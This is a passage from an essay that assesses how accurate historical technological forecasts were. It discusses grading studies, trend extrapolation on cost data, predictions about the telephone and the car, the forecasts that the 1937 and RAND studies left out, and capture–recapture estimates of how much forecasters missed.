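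| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 about 2020 | A tested system existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Albright | 100 about 2000 | Eight judges' average rating was "good" or better | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435, at least 10 years ahead | The event came within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |
| Fye and colleagues | Long-term part of about 300 | The event came within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |

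The timing rule accounts for a large part of the differences. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a certain weapon would exist in 2020, and engineers first built one in 2008. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks. Mullins would record a failure, because the forecast looked 24 years ahead and the event had to fall between about 2013 and 2027. Ignoring the dates would raise Mullins's success rate from 36% to 56%. Of the 423 forecasts left after setting aside 12 extreme cases, 236 described events that had happened at some time.

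But the timing rule can't explain why Mullins found a success rate more than twice that of Fye and colleagues, whose study came from the same research group. The mix of subjects doesn't explain it either, since 37% of Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded. The choice of texts probably explains at least part of the gap, because Muehlhauser's organization picked Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour. Most of Mullins's forecasts also looked more than 20 years ahead, while Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts that long as outliers. The rule favours very long forecasts, because it allows an error of nine years on a 30-year forecast but less than four years on a 12-year one.

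Mullins found that forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those that extended trends without numbers succeeded 41% of the time. The rate was 30% for forecasts from scenarios and games and 16% for those from expert opinion. These results appear to strongly support the idea that steady trends are easier to foresee.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because it depends on very few documents. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from Gordon and Helmer's RAND study. The numerical trend forecasts came from three reports whose success rates differed widely. NASA was right in 19 of 28 forecasts, the United Nations in 17 of 40 on the growth of cities, and the UN's food agency in only 2 of 10. The subjects also differed, since the UN was extending population figures while Gordon and Helmer had asked their experts about possible breakthroughs.

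The timing rule also favours forecasts of quantities that change slowly. It lets a 30-year forecast be up to nine years early or late. Something that grows by 2% a year grows by nearly 20% in nine years, so a forecast of its level could be about 15% too low or nearly 20% too high and still succeed. A forecast of a new machine fails if nobody ever builds it, however wide the window is.

Mullins compared each method with a random guess, which would succeed about 21% of the time if every event were bound to happen at some point within 59 years. Mullins concluded that every method was better than guessing. That conclusion does not follow for the experts, because their success rate was below 21%. The statistical test showed only that their shortfall could have been due to chance.

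Mullins also reported that the dates in long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. The RAND experts even seemed too cautious, since the events they predicted came an average of six years earlier than predicted. But Mullins could calculate this average only for events that had happened, and most of the RAND events had not. Leaving those out removes the most overoptimistic predictions. A few of the RAND forecasts also seemed to describe things that already existed in 1964, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers, which was predicted by 1984 although the bazooka dates from 1942.

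### Testing a trend on past data

Forecasts of pure quantities are much easier to test, because a computer can make thousands of them from old data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, many industrial chemicals, and beer in Japan. For each one, they picked past years and used only the data up to then to forecast later costs. They made 6,391 such forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

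They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The last term, nₜ, is that year's random shock. Each shock shifts the cost permanently, so if a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, the model's forecasts for all later years are higher too.

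To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond started from the latest cost and added the drift τ times. They had to estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes. If K is the usual size of a yearly shock, as estimated from the same data, the average squared error, measured in units of K, should be:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate over the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift, and it grows with the length of the forecast and shrinks with more past data. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate K too. The table gives the typical error, the square root of this formula, as a multiple of K.

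| Years ahead | Using 5 yearly changes | Using 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

A 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes has about nine times the typical error of a one-year forecast based on the same data. With 33 yearly changes, the ratio is less than six, and the one-year error is also smaller.

Real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. They added a number for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next, and set it at 0.63, the value that best fitted the errors. They therefore tuned the model on the same data they used to test it, but that one value fitted well at nearly every horizon up to 20 years.

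They then used the model to forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Their figures imply a middle forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% chance that the price would be between about 2 cents and $1.13. They gave about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. This range is very wide, even though solar panel prices have followed one of the steadier long-term trends.

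The test has two limits that matter for long-range forecasting. First, it had less data for horizons beyond 11 years, where progress tended to be slightly slower than the model predicted. This gives a little support to Kay and Luu. Second, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power, which had become two or three times more expensive.

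Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s, and nobody could then have known that only solar would get steadily cheaper. Farmer and Lafond therefore tested how well people can extend a trend in technologies that did improve, without testing whether people can tell early on which ones will. Experts did badly at judging this early on, since for several decades they forecast American nuclear costs at about a third of the actual costs.

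Knowing more about a technology may not help much in predicting its cost. Many analysts prefer to predict cost from the total number of units made, on the theory that manufacturers learn by producing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with extending the cost trend over time, and found it only slightly better. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

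### When a trend breaks

A forecast that extends a steady trend can be far off if the trend breaks. For decades before 1973, energy use in the United States rose in step with national income. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reports that the last official forecast before that year's oil embargo assumed energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year. The forecast put energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules, nearly twice the actual figure of 103.

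The embargo made Americans pay attention to efficiency, and energy use stopped rising in step with income. Forecasters were slow to accept this. In 1975 a co-author of the official forecast reduced the figure for 2000 to 172 exajoules, which was still far too high. Four years later, the economists Hudson and Jorgenson predicted 168. The oil and electricity prices they assumed were close to the actual prices in 2000, so prices don't explain their error. Later critics said that such models could not represent new technology that people develop in response to events.

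A forecast can also be right for a particular year even though the trend behind it is wrong. In 1963 the research group Resources for the Future forecast energy use up to 2000, and its figure for 1980 was about right. Energy use had grown faster than the group expected before the 1973 oil embargo and slower afterwards, and the two errors cancelled out. Its middle forecast for 2000, 141 exajoules, was more than a third too high.

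Craig and colleagues criticised the forecasters most for underestimating their uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a rough idea of how uncertain they should have been. Suppose the official forecasters in 1972 had 20 years of data, and growth in energy use usually varied by about three percentage points from year to year. If fast and slow years came in runs, as they do for technology costs, a typical error over 28 years would be a factor of about 1.4. The actual error was a factor of nearly two. An error that large should happen about once in 15 forecasts, so a careful forecaster would have included it in the range.

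This break left forecasters expecting too much energy use, but trends can also speed up. Kott (2019) measured the power of weapons from longbows to tanks, based on the energy a weapon could direct at a target each second, relative to its weight. This measure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Someone who extended the old trend from 1800 would have expected weapons to become four times as powerful by 1920. On Kott's figures, they became about 90 times as powerful. Nobody was measuring this in 1800, and Kott devised the measure knowing the whole history. Even so, the figures show that a trend can speed up after five centuries and produce far more change than anyone extending it would expect.

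### What a correct curve leaves out

A forecast can get a trend right and still leave out most of what people want to know. A solar cell cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and its first practical use was to power the Vanguard I satellite in 1958. A correct forecast made then of the price in every year up to 2013, when it was 82 cents per watt, would not have shown that people would use solar cells on roofs, in solar farms and in pocket calculators. To predict those uses, the forecaster would have had to think of each one and work out how cheap solar cells had to be before anyone would want them for it.

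A price curve helps forecasters with a use that someone has already thought of. Farmer and Lafond show how to estimate when solar panels would become cheaper than a rival. If the rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price stayed level, solar would have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. This method requires someone to name the rival first. That fits Albright's results, in which forecasters did well on uses for cheap computing that they could already imagine.

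Kott's curve for the power of weapons rose fairly smoothly for centuries at a time, even as muskets replaced bows and rifles replaced muskets. Kott argued that each type of weapon improves quickly and then levels off, so the overall trend continues only because new types keep arriving. If he is right, anyone who extends the curve is betting that people will invent something new, without having to say what it is. A forecaster could correctly predict the power of weapons in 2050 without foreseeing what kinds of weapons they would be.

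### A fairer comparison

To test whether new developments are harder to foresee than trends, researchers would need the same people to predict both, and would have to grade the predictions in the same way. Two of the NASA reports in Mullins's study come fairly close to this. *Outlook for Space* extended trends with numbers, and 19 of its 28 forecasts succeeded (68%). *A Forecast of Space Technology*, from 1976, extended trends without numbers, and 15 of its 37 succeeded (41%). If forecasts in both reports were equally likely to succeed, chance would produce a difference at least this large only about 4% of the time.

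Both reports had the same agency, subject and timing rule, but Mullins did not record whether the same people wrote them. Mullins also did not separate new kinds of technology from improvements to old ones. The graders had to interpret every *Outlook* forecast to some degree, and nearly four-fifths to a moderate degree, so some of the *Outlook*'s advantage may have come from generous readings.

A test would also have to make the two kinds of prediction equally difficult, because anyone can make a forecast of a quantity safe by giving a wide enough range. One solution would be to ask each forecaster for ranges they are 80% sure of and for new developments they think are 80% likely. Before anyone knew the results, other people would decide which developments counted as new. If about 80% of the ranges were right but only 40% of the new developments happened, the forecasters would be better at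 predicting trends than new developments.

The forecasters should also name new developments that they consider unlikely, because the views differ on these. Clarke's view implies that developments given a 10% chance should happen much more than 10% of the time, while Kay and Luu's implies that those given an 80% chance should happen much less than 80% of the time. Both could be true, as they were for Tetlock's political experts. If neither is true, the record is better than either group of critics believes. Kahn and Wiener's list of 25 "less likely" possibilities would be an easy place to start, since it has the same target date as their main list and includes rough odds.

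## Whether the effects of inventions are harder to foresee than the inventions

Someone can predict an invention correctly and still be wrong about what people will do with it. According to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), the historian Jill Lepore read forecasts from 1968 about life in 2018 and concluded that inventors had built most of the predicted machines, but that most of those machines had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated". One of the forecasters, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text and control distant computers almost as widely as they used the telephone, but he admitted that he could not guess how this would affect the world.

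### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

Lepore was giving an impression, but Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, systematically compared predictions Americans made between 1890 and 1940 with what had happened since. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and those about the effects of new technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself.

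Wise also found no significant difference in how often predictions of change and predictions of no change failed. Predictions of no change should have failed more often if forecasters are too timid, as Clarke said, and less often if they promise too much, as Kay and Luu said. The result counts against the simple form of both views, though the two kinds of error could still be common in different subjects and cancel out in the total.

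Forecasters' accuracy was at best weakly related to their general technical expertise, and unrelated to their expertise in the particular subject. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, mention a later study in which high school seniors predicted whether a technology would succeed as well as industry experts and academics did. These results fit poorly with Luu's view that many of the futurists' failures came from ignorance of their subjects.

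Predictions of effects may score lower partly because an invention can change society only if somebody builds it and people use it. Suppose half of all predicted inventions arrive, and forecasters are right about the effects of 70% of those. They would score 50% on inventions and only 35% on effects, even though they understood the effects better.

In 1946 the sociologist William Ogburn published a book on how aviation would affect 21 areas of life. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* quotes his conclusion that aviation would probably reduce the number of births slightly. Ogburn reasoned that families had put off having a child to afford a car, and that some would do the same to afford an aircraft. He was wrong about who would own aircraft. Very few families bought one, so nobody found out whether he was right about what they would have given up.

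### The car and the parking space

The car is a better test because it arrived, and Clarke counted it among the expected inventions. Isaac Asimov thought that a writer in 1880 who wanted to say something useful about cars should have predicted the parking problem. The writer would have had to imagine millions of people owning cars, driving them to the same places, and leaving them parked for hours.

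Wells came close in 1901. He assumed that most people would travel at most an hour each way to work, so a city's size depended on how far they could go in an hour. If that distance is *r* miles, the city can cover π*r*² square miles.

| How people travel | Miles in an hour | Area in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 | 50 |
| By horse | 8 | 200 |
| By a cheap 30-mile-an-hour service | 30 | 2,800 |
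| By the fastest services Wells expected by 2000 | 100 | 31,400 |

Doubling the speed of travel quadruples the land within reach, so cities could gain population and still become far less crowded. Wells compared four million people on 50 square miles (80,000 per square mile) with 40 million on 31,000 square miles (about 1,300 per square mile). He concluded that the words "town" and "city" would become as obsolete as "mail coach", and that nearly all of Britain south of the Highlands would become one loosely built "urban region".

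Wells had previously believed the opposite. London's population had grown about sevenfold in a century, and he had assumed it would keep growing that way, with people packed into gigantic tenements. He changed his mind when he asked what had made people crowd together. Extending the trend had misled him about city life, and he got a much better picture by working out what caused it.

| Subject | What Wells expected | What happened |
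|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | By 2000, Londoners could choose to live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter | Commuters spread across southern England, though few lived a hundred miles out |
| Roadside trade | Restaurants, tea houses and repair shops along the new roads | All of these came, and so did restaurants that serve people in their cars |
| Town centres | Sheltered streets for walkers, with lifts and moving platforms | Cars filled most centres, and moving platforms are found mainly in airports |
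| Shopping and office work | People would order goods and do business from home by telephone | Both became common, but mostly through the internet |
| Aircraft | People would fly, but this would not seriously change transport | Airlines took over most long-distance passenger travel |

Wells missed the parking shortage even though he had thought hard about traffic. He saw that widening streets would make the jams at junctions worse. He also knew that motor vehicles had to be kept somewhere, because he expected haulage companies to make money by storing and repairing them. But he described the private car as an improvement on first-class rail travel, and expected the crowds in the centre to use buses and moving platforms. To foresee the shortage, he would first have had to foresee how many ordinary people would own cars.

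The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree graded all of Wells's book in 2007 and found about 80% of its predictions at least partly right. That is a generous standard, and Wells is a favorable case because he is famous partly for being right. Still, his chapters on transport show that a forecaster can work out large social effects decades ahead if the invention already exists and the effects follow from a stable habit, such as the hour's journey to work.

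### What people expected of the telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool was one of the 1968 forecasters whom Lepore thought most prescient. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he examined 186 predictions made over 65 years. Some were only about how people would use the telephone. Others were about how society would change, whether or not the forecaster named the use that would cause the change. Pool thought some people had forecast well and others badly, and that it was hard to say what set the good forecasters apart. Book and Frontani report that the best ones had considered the market and the technology together.

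Elon University lists many of the social predictions about the telephone that Pool recorded. People expected it to draw residents out of the cities, make working arrangements more flexible, take business from the post office, bring world peace, and help doctors, police and criminals. John Carty, an AT&T engineer, made one of the best technical predictions in 1891, when he called telephony without wires "one of the interesting possibilities". He also made one of the worst social predictions, that a world telephone system would require a common language, or a common understanding of languages, and join everyone on earth in one brotherhood.

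Other people correctly foresaw an effect but expected it to come from the wrong device. In the late nineteenth century, the telephone seemed like a good way to broadcast. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight* describes a telephone newspaper that opened in Hungary in 1893 and eventually had more than six thousand subscribers. They could listen to news and stock prices by day and to plays and concerts in the evening. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people in slippers and dressing gowns choosing from all the public entertainments given that day in every city. People did come to spend their evenings this way, but with radio and television. Judging Bellamy's forecast only by what became of the telephone would miss how much he foresaw.

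Predictions are even harder to grade when an invention has opposite effects. People worried that the telephone would destroy privacy, and operators and neighbours on shared lines did listen in. But callers could discuss private matters without writing them down, and a call often replaced an unexpected visit. Someone who predicted more privacy and someone who predicted less could both point to evidence.

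Elon University adds that people later predicted almost exactly the same effects for the internet. This makes the successes less impressive. If people expect every new means of communication to spread democracy, empty the cities and help criminals, some of their predictions will come true even if nobody understood the particular invention. As a baseline, researchers could apply the effects predicted for the telephone, unchanged, to the internet and see whether the internet's own forecasters did any better.

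Book and Frontani collected 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995 but did not grade them, because most were too vague. The ones definite enough to grade were mostly numerical. In 1994 Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet, expected 300 million users by the end of the decade, which was roughly right. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed a billion by 2000, about five years too early. Negroponte also said that the network was creating "a new, global social fabric", which user counts could not confirm or refute. Wise's finding may therefore depend on which predictions of effects were definite enough for him to check.

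Even the people building the web, who knew the technology extremely well, disagreed about its purpose and what the public would want from it. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented it, wanted a serious medium for exchanging ideas and worried about people using it for fun. Marc Andreessen, who worked on the browser that made it popular, wanted pictures and a mass audience.

Telephone companies have misjudged the public too. France's telephone company was surprised when people used its phone-book terminals mostly for chat, according to lecture notes from Clemson University. In the 1960s, AT&T expected the picture telephone to be a great success, but customers disliked the extra cost and feared for their privacy. In 2001 the company concluded that people did not want to be seen on the phone. Two years later Skype appeared, running on computers that people already owned, and video calls eventually became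 ordinary. The journalist Kate Field had predicted in 1878 that people talking across hundreds of miles would see each other. She was right, but her prediction could not have helped anyone decide when to build a picture telephone.

### Forecasts that resemble the news

To predict the effects of an invention, a forecaster has to imagine the society that will use it, and usually imagines the present one. William Preece, the British Post Office's chief engineer, said in 1878 that Americans needed the telephone more than the British did, because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. He did not allow for the possibility that Britain would have fewer of them in the future. *Asking the wrong questions* (Evans, 2017) describes a 1990 telecommunications report that correctly predicted homes would have networked computers that sent data across borders. But because the report focused on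 new uses for the telephone network, it missed how far general-purpose computers and software would shape everything else.

The economist Scott Sumner made a broader version of this argument on Econlib in May 2024. He recalled how people's expectations of the twenty-first century had changed during his life. In the 1960s, when transport had been improving quickly, they expected space travel and supersonic airliners. In the 1970s, after rapid population growth and interruptions to food and energy supplies, they expected overpopulation and shortages. After communism collapsed in eastern Europe, they expected peaceful democratic capitalism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they expected a long conflict between the West and the Muslim world. By about 2010, they expected a Chinese century. Sumner concluded that we learn more from forecasts of the century about the year they were made than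 about the century itself.

A reader replied that other examples would support the opposite story. Svante Arrhenius estimated in the late nineteenth century how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and people were already worrying about falling birth rates in the 1920s. Sumner answered that he doubted current trends would be the dominant ones of the century, but that he had not said they would stop.

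His argument is therefore more about what the forecasts leave out than about how often they are right. Each of these forecasts could be correct, as the forecasts of global warming have been, and the set would still leave out whatever is not yet in the news. The EU Institute for Security Studies has found that forecasting from current news also produces false predictions. Its *What we got wrong*, a review of events that its analysts expected and that never happened, lists overestimating current issues and trends as the first pattern of error.

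Another of Sumner's readers suggested that some widely shared fears don't come true because governments and investors respond to them. If so, a failed warning about an invention's effects may have been a good forecast of what would have happened if nobody had acted on it.

Sumner chose his examples from memory, but someone could test his claim by sampling forecasts from each decade and comparing their subjects with what newspapers covered in the year each forecast was written and in the year it was about. Wells might score highly on this test, because he tried to get free of what he called "acquiescence in the familiar".

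### Why new things stop feeling strange

People may also fail to notice strange developments that have already happened. In the Ribbonfarm essay *Welcome to the Future Nauseous* (2012), Venkatesh Rao argued that people live in a "manufactured normalcy field", a sense that the present isn't changing, which habit and good design maintain. They accept a new technology when they can treat it as a version of something they already know. Airlines limit how steeply their planes climb and turn, so that passengers travelling at 500 miles an hour behave much as they would on a train. People think of a smartphone, which is a hand-held computer, as a phone, but Rao pointed out that they could just as naturally have thought of it as a calculator that makes calls.

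He thought products that demand very different habits usually fail, so the successful ones are those whose designers have hidden what is new. This would help explain why Clarke and Kay can both seem right. Engineers can replace the machinery with something that would have baffled Benjamin Franklin, while the people using it still read pages, make calls and sit in rows of seats.

Rao overstated the point when he wrote that technological change leaves human behaviour "minimally altered". The car changed where millions of people live. Rao himself gave another counterexample, which is that plentiful food has made many people obese and no designer has been able to hide that from them. The theory is also hard to test. In *When Business As Usual Ends*, Rao added that too much change can make the field collapse, leaving people anxious and making normal life seem weird. If calm shows that the field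 is working and anxiety shows that it has collapsed, hardly any observation could count against the theory.

People surely get used to new things, as Leech noticed while grading the novelists. This distorts any attempt to measure strangeness afterwards, because inventions seem less strange once they arrive, while those that never came still look strange. In 1900 a video call and a personal flying platform would both have sounded fantastic, but today only the flying platform does. Suppose forecasters predicted 30 strange inventions that never came, and 30 equally strange ones that nobody had predicted came instead. A grader today might still find all 30 failed predictions strange but only 10 of the inventions that arrived. The grader would conclude that the future was a third as strange as forecast, when it was exactly as strange.

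This bias favours Kay's view and is likely to be worst for the most successful inventions, because people use them every day. Historians can reduce it by looking for what people wrote when they first encountered an invention, including jokes and complaints.

### What evidence would settle it

Pool's 186 telephone predictions would be a good place to start. Since the telephone did arrive, no prediction about its effects could have failed for lack of the invention. Researchers could grade the predictions about uses and about society by the same rules. If the predictions about society still did much worse, Wise's result would reflect a real difficulty in foreseeing effects.

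Anyone grading the forecasts would also have to decide what caused what. It is easy to check that people moved out of the cities, but much harder to show that the telephone caused the move, because they were also buying cars. American Heritage quotes Pool's warning that "postdiction is almost as hard as prediction". Some of the difficulty with effects may therefore come from grading the forecasts, and better forecasters would not remove it.

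New forecasts could avoid more of these problems. Each forecaster would give one probability that an invention will be in wide use by a certain date, and another that it will have a particular effect if it is. The second probability would be scored only if people had taken up the invention, so a forecaster like Ogburn would lose points for predicting the family aircraft but not for predicting its effect on births. Some effects are too hard to define in advance. For those, Muehlhauser mentions the option of writing a vague forecast and having a human judge it later, though this can be very expensive. To deal with Rao's problem, a separate panel would rate how strange each effect sounds at the time of the forecast and seal the ratings, so the later judges would need to decide only whether the effect had happened.

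## How much forecasters left out, and whether it can be estimated

Coverage is the share of important developments that someone predicted. To measure it, a grader has to start from what happened and search the old forecasts for it. Hardly anyone has done this systematically, but people often accuse particular studies of missing important developments. An American government study from 1937 is one of the most often criticized.

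### The thirteen inventions of 1937

William Ogburn, the sociologist who later wrote about family aircraft, directed the study, which the National Resources Committee published in 1937 as *Technological trends and national policy, including the social implications of new inventions*. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, it ran to 450,000 words, and President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise.

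*A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper account of the study, reports the committee's case for the work, which was that America might have looked very different if its government had foreseen in 1900 how the telephone, car, aeroplane, motion picture, rayon and radio would develop. All of these except the aeroplane already existed in some form in 1900, so the committee was largely asking what would become of existing inventions.

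The thirteen inventions the study singled out fit this aim. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) lists them as the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic fibre, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, car trailers, petrol made from coal, steep-flight aircraft such as helicopters, and crops grown in tanks instead of soil. Most became common, though petrol from coal never became a major American fuel. The list did well as a set of predictions, but every invention on it was already known in 1937.

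Critics often say that the study missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar and jet engines. None of the four is on its short list of thirteen inventions, but a passing mention of any of them elsewhere in the 450,000 words would make the critics partly wrong. The four omissions from the list also have very different explanations.

| Missing from the thirteen | What people knew in July 1937 |
|---|---|
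| Nuclear energy | Physicists had split atoms, but nobody had discovered uranium fission |
| Antibiotics | Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, but nobody had turned it into a usable drug |
| Radar | British and American engineers had built working sets, which their governments kept secret |
| Jet engines | Frank Whittle had patented a design and had first run an engine that April |

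Ogburn's committee could have read about penicillin and jet engines, but not about fission, because Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch did not publish their paper on it until February 1939, according to a history from the National Academies. Radar was secret, so more imagination would have helped the committee little without access to military laboratories. A coverage score would count all four as misses, although only fission depended on a fact that nobody yet knew.

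### What the RAND panels left off their lists

The 1964 RAND study is easier to check, because Gordon and Helmer printed their panels' final lists. The lists have 136 entries, including some repeats: 31 on science, 25 on automation, 48 on space and 32 on weapons. The table compares them with eight developments that were important by 2014, fifty years later.

| Development | Closest entry on the final lists |
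|---|---|
| Shops that take payment electronically from a bank | Direct link from stores to banks |
| The internet | Central data store with wide access; automatic libraries |
| Computers in most homes | Newspapers and magazines printed in the home |
| Satellite navigation | Satellites for communication and weather |
| Scanners that show the inside of the body | Automated interpretation of medical symptoms |
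| Genetically modified crops | Changing genes to control hereditary defects |
| Mobile phones | Nothing close |
| Babies conceived outside the body | Nothing close |

A strict grader would accept only the link between stores and banks, which gives coverage of one in eight developments, or about 12%. A lenient grader who accepted every near match would credit the study with six, or 75%. Someone who picked eight other developments could also easily get a different answer.

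Panel members had thought of some developments that are missing from the final lists. The science panel's first list of 49 breakthroughs included shrinking electronics to the molecular level, collecting solar energy for power, and storing electricity efficiently. All three have since become large fields of research and industry, but none is on the final list, which kept telepathy, gravity control and the breeding of intelligent apes for simple labour.

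The panel's members had also suggested that computing machines might become the most significant source of intelligence on Earth. The consensus was that this would take decades if it ever happened. The panel was right about the fifty years it had been asked to consider, but the final list left out this possibility too, so its readers would not have learned that anyone had raised it.

Some of these losses came from the way Gordon and Helmer ran the study. After the second questionnaire, they found reasonable agreement on 10 of the 49 items. Of the other 39, they pursued the 17 they judged worth further questions and dropped 22. The weapons panel suggested 58 systems, and 26 were dropped because most members thought them infeasible or ineffective. Gordon and Helmer saw some merit in the objection that their method was biased against the "far-out predictor". They thought they should have pressed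 harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and kept some of the items they had rejected early.

Asking many people still turned up ideas that the two researchers had not thought of. They published a list of the suggestions that surprised them, including that countries might make territorial claims to the sea. In 1982 a United Nations convention gave coastal states economic rights over waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The researchers were also surprised that the panel had not ruled out gravity control, which nobody has achieved.

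### The 1967 list and other searches

The RAND lists had no mobile phone, but three years later Kahn and Wiener included the possibility of two-way pocket phones among their 100 likely innovations. Their best-known omission, which Kay noticed, is the miniaturisation that gave people their own computers.

It is hard to say what else Kahn and Wiener left out, because some of their items were so broad. Their item on lasers listed sensing, communication, cutting and several other uses, then added a catch-all for other purposes. Sending data through glass fibres is plainly communication, but barcode scanners and laser eye surgery are harder to grade. A lenient grader would count these as sensing and cutting, while a strict one would say that Kahn and Wiener foresaw neither. Broad items therefore raise a forecaster's coverage as well as the hit rate, but give readers little idea of what to expect.

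Coverage also depends on whose forecasts count. In *Technological predictions*, Wang read a selection of forecasts that Popular Mechanics printed between 1903 and 1970, and thought that people had not foreseen mobile phones, the internet or "software as we know it". Yet the magazine predicted in 1938 that newspapers would be sent by radio to a machine in the home, in 1940 that people would make video calls, and in 1957 that doctors would diagnose patients virtually. One of Wang's readers credited "A Logic Named Joe", a short story from 1946, with foreseeing personal computers, networks and something like Google. If one obscure story is enough, coverage of the internet is much better than Wang thought, although few people in 1946 could have known which of that year's stories to believe.

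A simple count can also hide how much an omission matters. *Welcome to the Future* describes a 1981 book of predictions whose compilers consulted four experts on sex. The experts correctly expected more people to use condoms to prevent disease, but they missed AIDS, which American doctors first described that year. This counts as one hit and one miss, even though it is an almost complete failure when weighted by deaths.

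### How to draw up a fair list

To measure coverage properly, researchers need a list of important developments that doesn't depend on what they remember or on what they know the forecasters missed. They could start from records that people kept for other reasons, such as records of what households owned, how they spent their time, what they died of and what firms bought. A development would go on the list if it passed a fixed threshold in one of these records, such as reaching a quarter of households or causing one death in a hundred.

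People who have not read the forecasts should compile the list of developments. They would also need a rule for what counts as a separate development, to decide, for example, whether to list email and online shopping separately from the internet. A different group would then look for each development in the forecasts. They might give credit only if the description would have let a reader at the time recognise the development when it came. For each miss, they would record whether the necessary discovery had been made, whether it was secret, and whether people had considered the idea and rejected it.

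These records would still leave gaps. Nuclear weapons, for example, would fail both tests, because hardly anyone owns one and they have killed few people since 1945. A panel of historians could add such cases, but this would reintroduce some hindsight. Researchers could report coverage with and without the additions, and under both strict and lenient matching, to show how much the results depend on these choices.

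### Estimating from two lists

Even a careful list will be incomplete. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see, and statisticians have worked on it for decades. Bunge and Fitzpatrick, in *Estimating the Number of Species*, note that the same question comes up when estimating how many dies were used to strike an ancient coinage or how many words an author knew. Smithson (2019), in *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces*, found very few guidelines for forming beliefs about possibilities that can't all be listed, and suggested borrowing from the biologists.

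One of their methods is capture–recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and lets them go. If 60% of a later catch is marked, the marked fish probably make up about 60% of the fish in the lake.

Forecasts can take the place of the catches. Suppose one group of forecasters predicted 60 important developments that came true, another predicted 50, and 30 were on both lists. The group with 60 therefore found 30 of the other group's 50, or 60%. If it found the same share of all important developments, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. The usual formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

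60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different developments, so 20 were on neither and the combined coverage is 80%.

The method assumes that the groups worked independently and that every development was equally easy to foresee. If some developments were much harder than others for both groups, the estimate will be too low. Suppose there were 150 developments, 50 easy and 100 hard. Each group predicts 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each has 50 correct predictions. They share about 33 of these, 32 easy and one hard. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 33, or about 76 developments, which implies that the two groups missed only 9. They actually missed 83, and 81 of those were hard.

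A development that neither group could have imagined doesn't affect any number in the formula, so the estimate would stay the same even if there were a thousand of them. So capture–recapture gives, at best, a minimum for how much forecasters missed, and it is weakest for strange developments.

Old forecasts share many blind spots. *Welcome to the Future* found that futurists wrote mostly about governments, technology and science, and neglected art, sex and religion. Nearly all the science fiction writers who imagined a trip to the Moon assumed private enterprise would organise it. Forecasters also read each other's work. Gordon and Helmer's bibliography recommends Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, and more than half of their 82 respondents were RAND staff or consultants. Kahn had worked at RAND before he founded the Hudson Institute. Comparing the RAND lists with the 1967 list would therefore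 make both look more complete than they were. Comparing the RAND panels with each other would be no better, because every respondent received the questionnaires for all six.

The estimate can also be too high. If one group wrote mainly about medicine and the other about space, they would share few predictions even if together they had found nearly everything. The result also depends on how a grader decides whether two descriptions refer to the same thing. If the grader finds 25 matches in the original example instead of 30, the estimated total rises from 100 to 120 and the number missed from 20 to 35.

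### The chance that the next case is new

The Good–Turing rule needs only one set of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a biologist has seen 200 animals, and 30 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 30/200, or 15%.

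This works because the 201st sighting should be about as likely to show a new species as the last of the 200 would be if we shuffled them. That last sighting shows a new species only if the species appears nowhere else among the 200. This is true of 30 sightings, so the chance is 15%.

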